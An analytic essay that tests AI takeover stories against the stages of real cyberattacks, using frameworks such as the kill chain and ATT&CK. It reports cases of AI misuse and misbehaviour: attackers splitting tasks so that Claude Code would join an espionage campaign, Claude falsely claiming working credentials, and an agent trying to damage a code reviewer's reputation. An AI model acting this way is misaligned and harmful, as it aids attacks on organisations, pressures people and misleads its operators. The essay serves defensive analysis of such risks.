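# Testing AI takeover stories against the stages of a real cyberattack

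## Takeover stories and the stages of a cyberattack

Published accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control often contain a sentence like "the AI hacks the power grid". Doing so would take many steps. The attacker must find out which companies run the grid and what equipment they use, get into one company's computer network, and gain enough authority there to do more than read an employee's email. It must then reach the machines that control generators and switches, learn what each command does at that particular plant, and send commands that the plant's safety equipment will not override. After that, it must stop the engineers from retaking control. A national grid also has many owners, so the attacker must repeat most of this work for each one.

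Security analysts have long broken real intrusions into stages much like these, and the same stages offer a way of reading the stories.

### Why people write takeover stories

A takeover story is a published scenario, fictional or analytic, in which AI systems gain control that humans did not intend and cannot easily take back. The infrastructure seizure is the part of the story where the AI systems gain control of computing, networks or physical systems such as power and water. People write these stories for different reasons, which affect how much it matters if a story leaves out steps in the hacking.

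Some takeover stories are meant as forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe the arrival of superhuman AI period by period, with predictive accuracy as their stated goal. They argue that describing a whole scenario raises questions that vaguer claims hide, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. But the scenario covers a good deal of hacking in very few words. At one point, a fictional AI company's safety team finds that its model might be able to "hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection" and work from that base. Each step left unstated is still a prediction, and the forecast's accuracy depends on it.

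The same text can also serve to persuade. Inference Magazine's review recommends reading *AI 2027* both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convert the reader to its authors' outlook. A vague sentence about hacking may help a persuasive story, because readers who know little about networks fill in the steps themselves and experts have nothing definite to object to.

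Other stories are used to train officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers. They first face a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and about a week later in game time they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. The infrastructure seizure appears in a footnote, according to which AI controls robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power. Girven describes the wider RAND series of 52 runs across nine scenarios and gives its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers similar exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France respond to a crisis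 where criminals exploit a fictional AI model for cyberattacks.

The gap is mostly harmless in practice exercises, since people can rehearse a response to a disaster without knowing what caused it. It matters more when someone cites the results. Many of the RAND players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far, but the designers had written that spread into the scenario.

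### One intrusion from start to finish

An invented company makes ceramic tiles. It has 300 staff, an office, and a factory next door with two kilns. A gang wants to extort money from the company.

The gang begins with *reconnaissance*, the study of a target before trying to enter it. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour, and describes the aim of this stage as gathering information to plan later operations. The gang reads the company's website, the professional profiles of its staff, and a job advertisement that names its accounting software. It now knows who works there, which systems face the internet and whom it might impersonate. It has no access yet and has done almost nothing the company could notice.

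*Initial access* is the first foothold inside the network. One of the gang phones the company's IT help desk, pretends to be a salesman who has locked himself out while travelling, and talks the technician into resetting his password. The gang can now act inside the network as that salesman. According to MITRE's *Initial Access* page, a valid account may give continued access, but a change of password can cut it short. That could happen here as soon as the real salesman phones the help desk and has his password reset again.

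The salesman's account gives access to his mail and the price lists, but not to the payroll or control of other people's machines. *Privilege escalation* means gaining more rights on a system than the first foothold gave. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* page explains that intruders can often look around with ordinary rights but need higher ones to do what they came for. The gang finds a mistake in how the company set up its laptops and uses it to become an administrator on the salesman's. It now has the authority to switch off the settings that restrained it.

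The next stage is *lateral movement*, spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same organisation. A technician who once repaired this laptop left a login on it. The gang uses it to reach the file server, and from there the server that manages everybody's accounts, which gives it access to the whole office. In practice this stage and the previous one tend to alternate, because a new machine may hold a login with higher rights, and higher rights give access to more machines.

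The gang now turns to its *actions on objectives*, which are what an attacker came to do, such as stealing data, stopping a service or operating equipment. It copies the customer contracts and encrypts the order system so that the company can't ship tiles. This gives the gang leverage over the company, the first thing in the operation that it wanted for its own sake.

If the company had good backups, its staff would wipe the machines, restore the data and start shipping again, and the gang would soon lose its leverage. *Recovery denial* means preventing the victim from restoring or retaking its systems. MITRE's *Inhibit System Recovery* entry covers the basic version, in which intruders delete recovery data and turn off services that would help repair a system. The gang deletes the backups unnoticed before it encrypts anything, so the stages are in logical order, which can differ from the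 order in which they happen.

The phrase comes from Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the break-ins that the Google-owned security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, systematically targeted backups, the services that manage logins, and the software that runs many virtual machines on one computer. Their victims had to pay or rebuild. This stage gives the attacker time, and an extortionist may need only a few weeks. An AI system in a takeover story has to keep its access for as long as the takeover lasts, even though people can pull out cables and replace machines.

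### Credentials and vulnerabilities

The gang used credentials and a vulnerability to move through the tile company. A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of who someone is, such as a password, a digital key, or the token a browser stores after login so the user stays logged in. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets a person do something the owner meant to forbid. The salesman's new password and the technician's login were credentials, and the laptop's bad configuration was a vulnerability. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. If the software's maker has not yet released a fix, security people call the flaw a zero-day, because defenders have had no days to prepare.

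Both matter in real break-ins. By Kutscher's figures, attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, more than through any other method. Deceptive phone calls like the gang's came second at 11%, while deceptive email had dropped to 6%. Attackers also stole long-lived tokens, which got them past defences that would have stopped someone using a stolen password. On average, attackers were exploiting a vulnerability an estimated seven days before its patch came out.

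"The AI hacks" could mean that the AI finds an unknown software flaw or that it steals a credential. Finding a flaw takes research skill and a copy of the software to study, while stealing a credential may take only a convincing voice and a helpful technician. An intruder with a valid credential also looks much like an employee at work, which makes the theft hard to spot.

### Why an office network is not a turbine

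The gang broke into only information technology (IT), in this case office computers, servers and cloud services. It never touched the kilns, which run on operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that monitor and control physical equipment. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, IT systems "manage data" and OT systems "control physical world".

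A reboot is usually acceptable in an office but may not be in a plant that is in the middle of a process. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT components last 10 to 15, and many OT components run proprietary operating systems and protocols that office specialists have never used. The vendor usually makes software changes because they need so much care. NIST advises operators to put firewalls between the office and control networks and to give staff separate logins for each. Some controllers have a physical key, which should stay in the "run" position except while an engineer is programming the device.

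So suppose an intruder has become administrator of every office computer at a power company. The intruder can read the mail and stop the bills going out. To operate a turbine the same intruder also needs:

- a path into the control network, and credentials that work there;
- software that can issue commands in the controllers' own protocols;
- knowledge of what each setting does on this particular machine;
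- some answer to the safety systems, which exist to shut the plant down when it leaves its safe range.

Stopping a turbine is easier than running one, since a clumsy command may be enough to trigger a shutdown. In a story where the AI keeps electricity flowing to its own data centres, it has to be able to run turbines.

The barrier is lower than it used to be. Companies have connected their plants to business systems and opened them to remote access, and NIST warns that OT is now much less isolated from the outside world than older systems were. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a real attempt to cross the barrier in January 2026. An unknown attacker used two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, against the water utility that serves Monterrey in Mexico, and compromised its office network. The attacker had shown no prior interest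 in industrial equipment. While mapping the internal network, Claude identified a server that linked the office to the plant and rated it a valuable target. It went through the vendor's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically in large numbers. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT environment.

The case is good evidence that reaching the equipment is a separate task from compromising the office network. It is much weaker evidence of how hard that task is, because the barrier was a single password, only one attacker tried to get past it, and the models were those available last winter. Dragos concluded that AI had brought no new capability specific to industrial systems, but had made such systems more visible to intruders already in the office network.

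### The kill chain

The practice of dividing intrusions into stages owes much to *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They were dealing with well-funded groups that spent years trying to steal secrets, often with zero-days that antivirus software and patching could not stop. Ordinary incident response began only after a break-in had succeeded. The analysts borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, where it means the sequence of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging an enemy and then assessing the result. The military calls it a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole process. The analysts applied the idea to intruders and encouraged defenders to look for stages where they could interrupt an attack.

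Their chain has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (building the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (a channel for steering the compromised machine from outside), and actions on objectives. Most of these stages concern getting into the target's system. The six stages of the tile company example cover what happens afterwards in more detail, which is the part of a takeover story that needs the most explanation.

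Hutchins and colleagues argue that an intruder must get through every link in the chain, so a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them. They illustrate this with three attempts from a single campaign. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a zero-day in the process. In March the intruders return with the same exploit in new packaging, which gets past the earlier defences, but a defence further along the chain stops them. By June the defenders have protection at most of the links. Even an intruder with an excellent new exploit may therefore fail if they reuse everything else. Hutchins and colleagues conclude, against the usual view, that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

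A broken link stops only one attempt, though, and these attackers keep trying. The argument assumes that repeated attempts are expensive, so intruders save money by reusing tools and infrastructure, which defenders learn to recognise. Cheap AI labour weakens that assumption. In the Monterrey case, by Dragos' account, AI cut the time needed to make tools from days or weeks to hours. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced attacks have always demanded time, expertise, tools and infrastructure. The main danger they see in AI is that it could sharply reduce what the most demanding stages require. Those requirements can therefore change, and an estimate from 2011 or even 2025 may be too high.

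Hutchins and colleagues also point out that an analyst who detects an intrusion at a late stage can assume that the earlier stages succeeded, and has to reconstruct them. Almost the same applies to someone reading a story in which an AI already controls the power grid. The reader has to work out which stages the writer left out and what each would have needed in access, knowledge, time, tools, infrastructure and tolerance of being noticed. A missing stage isn't necessarily a mistake. It may be easy, or something else in the story may make it unnecessary, as when the grid's operators have already handed the controls to the AI.

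No agreed list of requirements exists to check the answers against. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It reports that experts disagree on what combination or level of capabilities a loss of control would require. In broad terms, it lists hiding from oversight, planning and acting alone in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control, and it adds that much depends on the access and permissions people give a system. Its non-exhaustive table of relevant capabilities includes deception, persuasion and self-replication, but has no entry for breaking into a network or operating the equipment behind it.

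## Choosing a framework and knowing what it leaves out

The six stages are one of several ways to divide up an intrusion, and the choice affects which gaps a reader finds in a story. Suppose a story contains the sentence "the AI broke into the power company, blacked out the capital and locked the engineers out". A reader whose framework covers only how intruders get in will ask how the AI broke in but overlook how it locked the engineers out. If the framework is a catalogue of several hundred techniques, the reader will find hundreds of omissions, most of which don't matter.

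### Five frameworks

Lockheed Martin's seven stages, from reconnaissance to actions on objectives, are useful for asking how the break-in worked, including what malicious file the AI built, how the file reached an employee, and which flaw it exploited. They also include command and control, which has no counterpart among the six stages. That stage matters here because an AI that runs the attack from rented servers may lose control of the systems it broke into when the hosting company switches those servers off.

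But the seventh stage covers the blackout, the lockout and the route from the first office computer to the control room, so a reader could fill in every stage and still not know how the AI reached the turbines. The model also suits attacks that use malware better than attacks that use stolen passwords. For example, the gang that phoned the tile company's help desk got in without a malicious file.

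ATT&CK for enterprises, which covers office and cloud systems, is much more detailed. The current version, 20, was released on 13 October 2026 and has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026). MITRE sorts them under 15 tactics: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration, and Impact. Version 18 had 14. According to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026), version 19 split the old Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking the tools that let defenders see what is happening. Two analysts who count tactics in the same story may therefore differ by one if they use different versions.

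A reader can use this catalogue to ask how the AI learned the layout of the power company's network (Discovery) and whose password it used (Credential Access). But the catalogue covers only observed behaviour, so it has no entry for a method that nobody has used yet. An entry's place in the catalogue also doesn't show how hard the technique is.

MITRE keeps a separate catalogue for industrial control systems, the equipment that runs plants and grids. Nine of its 12 tactics share their names with enterprise tactics, but two have no enterprise equivalent, and describing the blackout sentence requires both. Impair Process Control means manipulating, disabling or damaging the control of a physical process. Inhibit Response Function means stopping safety systems and operators from responding to a dangerous state. The shared tactic Collection also has a wider meaning here, because it includes gathering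 "domain knowledge" about the plant.

This catalogue has no Reconnaissance tactic. It starts when the attacker tries to enter the industrial systems, so a reader who used it alone would miss the whole office intrusion. It also draws on much less experience, with 10 campaigns and 14 groups in version 20 by MITRE's count, compared with 57 campaigns and 178 groups in the enterprise catalogue.

Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divide an attack on a plant into two stages. In the first, the intruder gets into the networks and gathers information. In the second, the intruder develops and tests an attack for that particular plant, then delivers, installs and executes it. A reader who applies this model to the blackout sentence would ask what the AI tested its attack on and how long the testing took. The other frameworks raise those questions much less directly.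 The model gives less detail on how an intruder gains access rights and spreads through the office network, and it ends when the attack runs, before anyone tries to restore the power.

Pols published the Unified Kill Chain in 2017. It merges Lockheed Martin's model with ATT&CK into 18 phases, grouped under "in", "through" and "out". The "through" group is the most useful for takeover stories because it covers the work between the first compromised machine and the one the attacker wants. But the model has no phases specific to physical equipment, and any short story looks incomplete against 18 phases. The blackout sentence would leave most of them empty, including some that a capable attacker might complete in minutes, so the number of missing phases depends on the framework as well as the story.

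### Matching the six stages

The table matches the six stages to each framework. Where the names differ, the match is a judgement about meaning.

| Stage | Lockheed Martin | ATT&CK, enterprise | ATT&CK, industrial | Assante and Lee | Pols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance; Discovery once inside | Discovery, once inside | Planning, in stage one | Reconnaissance; Discovery once inside |
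| Initial access | Delivery, Exploitation, Installation | Initial Access, Execution | Initial Access, Execution | Intrusion, in stage one | Delivery, Social Engineering, Exploitation |
| Privilege escalation | No stage of its own | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access | Privilege Escalation | No step of its own | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access |
| Lateral movement | Part of Actions on Objectives | Lateral Movement | Lateral Movement | Part of stage one | Pivoting, Lateral Movement |
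| Actions on objectives | Actions on Objectives | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | Collection, Impair Process Control, Impact | Stage two; stage one for data theft | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact, Objectives |
| Recovery denial | No stage of its own | Parts of Persistence, Defense Impairment and Impact | Parts of Persistence, Inhibit Response Function and Impact | No step of its own | Parts of Persistence, Defense Evasion and Impact |

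The last row shows the largest gap. Lockheed Martin's model ends when the intruder achieves the goal, because the company's analysts had spies in mind. A spy who has copied the files has little reason to stop the victim from restoring its computers.

ATT&CK covers the relevant behaviour but spreads it over several tactics. Creating a hidden account to return through belongs under Persistence, switching off security software under Defense Impairment, and deleting backups under Impact. Each can serve another purpose, such as staying unnoticed for a year while reading mail, so an analyst could tick all three without asking whether the power company's engineers could retake their control room. Inhibit Response Function comes closer for a plant, but MITRE defines it by the response to a failure or hazard, and that response may end long before repairs begin.

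The six stages give about the right level of detail for takeover stories, and they treat recovery denial as a separate stage. ATT&CK is more useful as a second step, for working out what a missing stage would involve. The two industrial frameworks are worth adding when the story involves physical equipment. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of attackers and defenders, combines frameworks in a similar way, using Lockheed Martin's chain for the progress of an attack and ATT&CK for the detail within each stage. ATT&CK-style matrices for a rogue AI now exist, including one in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026).

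### What attackers ask an AI to do

The largest test of ATT&CK on AI-assisted attacks comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each user had done with Claude, and matched the actions to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics that existed then.

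People have already sought an AI's help with every kind of aim in the enterprise catalogue, but with some far more often than others. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malware, and 84.4% used it for some form of defence evasion. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observations. Privilege escalation made up 2.4% of observations, and exfiltration and impact 2.8% each. Most users wanted help preparing an attack, and few wanted help inside a live network, where a takeover story usually needs the AI to be most capable.

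The 6.5% reflects what these users asked one company's models to do before losing their accounts, so it doesn't measure how hard lateral movement is for an AI. Some users may have moved through networks by hand or with another model, and others may never have got into a network at all. The figure also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic failed to catch.

Between the first and second halves of the year, observations of account discovery rose by 8.9%, while those of capability development fell by 12%. Account discovery usually means the attacker is already inside. The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that increase.

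Those ratings come from a score between 0 and 100 that adds together the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Because these are added rather than multiplied, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score instead of zero. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. Users who sought help with lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that difference may arise because the scoring gives heavy weight to work inside a network.

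The number of techniques was a poor guide to the risk score. The correlation between them was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The median user had 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have suggested a well-resourced and mature operation five years earlier.

### GTG-1002 and the missing entry

One case in the study, GTG-1002, scored the full 100. This is Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations in September 2025. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same as for dozens of medium-risk users. Several low-risk users had more than 30 techniques, so the group's list of techniques alone would not have drawn special attention.

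The campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) stood out for how it joined techniques together. Its framework split each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. The framework tracked progress and used the result of one task to set the next. The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source ones.

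Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and looking around inside, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the use of the exploit.

Guru and colleagues point out that version 18 of ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI that runs a whole chain of stages, decides in real time where to go next, or carries out an attack without human intervention. They could place all 13,873 of their observations in existing categories, but no category covered the behaviour that made GTG-1002 dangerous. They want MITRE to add categories that apply across the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

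Version 20 of ATT&CK added AI-related techniques. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide for security exams, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among them. Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions, so it describes the misuse of somebody's AI system rather than an AI conducting a campaign. MITRE's own entry for the GTG-1002 campaign lists mostly familiar techniques, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, using valid accounts and creating a local account. One item records that the group obtained access to an AI, but the same item would apply equally to someone who used a chatbot to write deceptive emails.

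The two accounts of this campaign also differ. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, while Anthropic's team counted 30. MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement, but its list contains no technique from the Lateral Movement tactic. Guru and colleagues include two: logging in to other machines remotely and exploiting services on them. Specialists differed this much over a real intrusion that Anthropic investigated in detail, so readers coding a few sentences of fiction should expect to disagree more.

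A takeover story can have the same gap if it gives a plausible method for each of the six stages but leaves out what connects them. Something has to carry the results of one stage into the next, notice when a step has failed, and choose another route. GTG-1002 shows that AI could do much of this in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could do it alone. Humans chose the targets, built the framework, and approved the move to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. In a long chain, an early false report of success can waste all the work that follows. In a story without human operators, the AI has to do the humans' work too, including checking its own results.

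### Does an AI attack follow a sequence?

A more basic doubt is whether to use stages at all. Bollinger and colleagues used public information and interviews with 14 practitioners to look for ways to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They considered three security frameworks, including ATT&CK, and judged the kill chain the least transferable to AI because it assumes an order that an autonomous system may not follow. One interviewee expected AI behaviour to be "scattered", with no recognisable campaign behind it. Another thought comparisons with human attackers were more restrictive than helpful, since analysts can usually infer what a human group wants from its politics, finances or history, and a rogue AI would have no such background.

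They give the example of an AI agent whose task was to get its code accepted. When the code was rejected, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. This made some sense as a way to get the code accepted, but it would puzzle an analyst, because nobody looking for the early stages of an intrusion would have expected it.

The objection is strong if the kill chain is read as a timetable, where reconnaissance finishes before access begins and each later stage starts only after the previous one ends. Even human attackers don't work like that. Rees warns students that intruders skip columns of the ATT&CK matrix, return to earlier ones, and may run discovery five times.

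But the stages can also describe dependencies. On this reading, when the AI in the blackout story sends the command to the switches, it must have a path to them, the authority to use them, and enough knowledge to choose the right command. It can acquire these in almost any order, and it can lose one and regain it. Jiang and colleagues build their simulation roughly this way, using a network of probabilities to represent how the stages depend on one another. They also map the possible routes between entry points, vulnerabilities and machines. The simulated attacker revises its choices as it learns more.

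GTG-1002 is a good test because its stages repeated and ran in parallel. By Anthropic's account, Claude scanned targets from outside, got into some of them, and then studied the network again from within. It extracted credentials, tested which systems accepted them, and used the results to map where it could go next. This would be hard to fit to a timetable, since reconnaissance and lateral movement kept alternating. But the dependencies between steps still held. Claude couldn't map the internal services before it had a foothold, or log in to a database before it had credentials that the database accepted.

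The campaign also ran against many targets at once, with Claude keeping a separate record for each. The intrusions progressed independently, so one could be at the data-theft stage while another was still looking for a way in. Within each intrusion, later steps still depended on earlier ones. But stopping one intrusion achieved less, because it did nothing to protect the other 29 or so organisations. Attacking many targets this way helps an AI that, like a spy, needs only a few successes out of many attempts, but it helps much less if the story requires control of every company that runs a national grid.

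The attack on Monterrey's water utility is a different test of the order of the stages, because the attacker seems to have adopted the objective of reaching the plant only halfway through. Later stages still depended on earlier ones, so the attacker, without a working password, got no further.

Reading the stages as dependencies limits what a reader can infer from a late-stage intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues could infer that the earlier stages had succeeded, but on this reading, the reader can infer only that the attacker had what those stages normally provide. An intruder may have bought the access from someone else. An AI system may have had it from the start, as in the second of Bollinger and colleagues' threat models, where an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent exceeds its intended limits. So the reader should ask whether the AI in the story had access and where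 that access came from, without assuming a break-in.

Unreadable goals are a less serious problem for stories than for real monitoring. Bollinger and colleagues want to recognise a rogue system from outside, perhaps before anyone knows what it is after. A takeover story usually reveals what the AI ends up controlling, so a reader can start there and work backwards through the dependencies. The exception is a story in which the AI gains power by pressuring people, as the agent in the code dispute tried to do. If the engineers are blackmailed into opening the control room, the AI still needs a way to have the switches operated, but it may not need to enter the network.

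## How to mark each stage of a story

To mark up a takeover story, a reader starts from what the AI controls at the end, works back to what it must have had beforehand, and records how much of that the author supplied. This takes six steps.

1. Choose one version of the story and keep to it, because versions differ in what they explain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they illustrate this with a long story about a fictional AI called Sable. The video channel AI in Context later retold the story in 40 minutes. It lists its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: it simplified or cut several plot points, and altered others to bring Sable closer to current AI systems. A stage missing from the video could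 still be in the book.

2. List every asset that the AI controls at the end, including any that appear only in a footnote. An asset is something with its own controls, such as a data centre, a fleet of drones or a power company's control room. "The grid" is too broad, since nobody can log in to a grid.

3. Work back from each asset to the access it requires. If the AI opens the switches at a substation, it must have sent a command that the switch controller accepts. To send it, the AI needed a login with enough authority and a path into the control network, and to get those it probably needed a foothold somewhere in the company. The reader can stop on reaching something the AI had from the start, such as an internet connection. Readers who don't know the equipment will need an engineer's help here.

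4. Code each of the six stages, for each asset, as stated, compressed, skipped or bypassed, and copy out the passage that justifies the code. A skipped stage has no passage of its own, so the reader copies the later passage that makes it necessary.

5. Count the separate targets. Two targets are separate if getting into one wouldn't give the AI access to the other. Forty power companies are forty targets, unless the author mentions something they share, such as a supplier whose software updates reach them all.

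6. Write a demand statement for every stage coded compressed or skipped. In both cases the reader still doesn't know how the AI did it.

Copying out passages is tedious, but it stops readers from crediting a story with details they supplied themselves. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies the same discipline to finding ATT&CK techniques in reports of real attacks. The software splits a report into single actions, ties each one to particular sentences, and keeps a technique only if those sentences fit MITRE's definition. On 150 reports, it scored 87% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented techniques, while the language model it uses scored 58% when simply told to reason step by step. Linking actions to sentences is only one part of the software, so it may not account for the whole gain.

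### Telling the codes apart

Each of these invented sentences would give a different code for initial access to a power company.

| Passage in the story | Code for initial access |
|---|---|
| "The AI phoned the help desk, posing as an engineer, and had a password reset." | Stated |
| "The AI broke into the power company." | Compressed |
| "The AI shut down the power company's substations." | Skipped |
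| "In March the power company had put the AI in charge of its substations." | Bypassed |

A stage is compressed, rather than skipped, if the story contains words that refer to the stage itself. "Broke into" compresses initial access because it refers to that stage without explaining how it happened. A story that says only "shut down the substations" skips initial access, because the phrase refers only to a result that initial access made possible.

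Broad verbs such as "hacked" are hard to mark, because a generous reader could take one verb to cover all six stages. A workable rule is to count such a verb as initial access only. Under this rule, "the AI hacked the grid" compresses initial access and skips privilege escalation and lateral movement.

A stage is coded as bypassed only if a passage in the story shows where the AI got what the stage would have provided. If the reader has to make up an explanation, perhaps by supposing that power companies will have handed their controls to AI by then, the stage is coded as skipped. Smith and colleagues gave the players in RAND's exercise a similar default, under which today's conditions and vulnerabilities persist unless the scenario specifies a change. This default is harder to apply to a story set decades ahead, but readers can still expect the author to mention any change on which the whole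 seizure depends.

A bypass covers only what the passage already gives the AI. An AI that already runs a company's email doesn't have to break into the office network, but it still needs a way to reach the turbines. Great intelligence doesn't count as a bypass, because even if it makes a password easy to steal, the AI still has to steal it.

### What a missing stage would cost

A demand statement covers five things: access, knowledge, time, tools and infrastructure, and tolerance of being noticed. A good model for writing one is the bottleneck analysis that Rodriguez and colleagues carried out at Google DeepMind in 2025. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with Google's records of other incidents, and picked out seven typical attack chains:

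- phishing, or deceptive messages;
- malware;
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic;
- interception of messages between two parties;
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in a web page that other people open.

To find out which phases of an attack cost the attacker most, they then chose 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet malware, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what each phase would cost to repeat if a colleague of median skill did the work without AI.

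The experts gave ranges for the working days and direct expenses, such as hardware, and rated their own confidence. They also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need. A second expert reviewed or commented on every case. The team converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

Weaponization, which means building the malicious file or tool, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Installation was a bottleneck in only two and accounted for 3%. So a story that opens with the AI already inside the network may leave out the most expensive work.

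One unusual campaign can greatly change an average. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds. A demand statement should therefore describe the particular target in the story rather than use an average. The experts also had a description of every step, so their estimates may leave out much of the cost of planning. The study uses Lockheed Martin's phases, so it has no separate figure for lateral movement or recovery denial.

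A demand statement can still use the method. It should specify who is doing the work, give a range, state how certain the estimate is, and separate what an ordinary specialist would need from the minimum that could be enough.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an AI model of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Those scores are now out of date, since by September 2025 Claude was exploiting flaws in real organisations' systems in the GTG-1002 campaign. The study's cost estimates are best used as a baseline for human attackers, with newer evidence for what an AI would need. Such evidence may be thinnest for recovery denial. An AI needs both evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence (keeping long-term access) to hold on to what it has seized. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential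 cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, found that existing evaluations often overlooked both.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is short enough to mark up in full. Smith and colleagues changed it slightly between its four runs in 2025, so the version to mark is the summary they published that October. The players may have heard more than it contains, since an expert briefed them and took questions.

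In the opening turn, a large cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It targeted autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run infrastructure such as water and power. Reports describe similar attacks worldwide. By the second turn, one week later in the game, the AI agents behind the attack have spread through equipment around the world and are taking control of factories.

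This gives seven assets: vehicles, drones, robots, water systems, power systems, factories, and the computers that the agents run on. The computers are included because software that spreads through "global digital infrastructure" has to run on somebody's machines.

| Stage | Vehicles, drones, robots, water, power | Factories and the agents' computers | Reason for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Skipped | Skipped | The agents hit particular kinds of equipment, with no account of how they studied it |
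| Initial access | Skipped | Skipped | The agents already control the equipment when they first appear |
| Privilege escalation | Skipped | Skipped | Operating the equipment takes authority, and nothing explains where they got it |
| Lateral movement | Skipped | Compressed | By the second turn the agents have "proliferated", by unknown means |
| Actions on objectives | Compressed | Compressed | Deaths, disruption and "taking control of factories", with no method |
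| Recovery denial | Skipped | Skipped | The agents are still spreading after a week, with no account of why nobody could remove them |

The summary leaves out every stage before the damage. The word "proliferated" describes the situation a week later, so it doesn't explain how the agents reached the vehicles in Los Angeles. The summary also describes the damage only briefly, without connecting the 26 deaths to any particular system.

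Under the default rule, the attacking agents had to get into the vehicles from outside, so initial access is not coded as bypassed. The summary describes the vehicles as targets of a cyberattack. Software already drives them, but no passage says that this software is the attacking agents.

The agents attacked at least six organisations, even if a single company ran all the equipment of each kind. The true number must be far higher, because the attacks happened across the United States and abroad. The agents could have reached a whole fleet of vehicles at once by corrupting one manufacturer's updates, but the summary mentions no such shortcut.

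A demand statement for getting into one water utility and reaching its controls might look like this:

- Access: a route into the control network, through the office or a supplier's remote connection, and a login that works there.
- Knowledge: what equipment the utility uses, and which commands would do harm at that plant.
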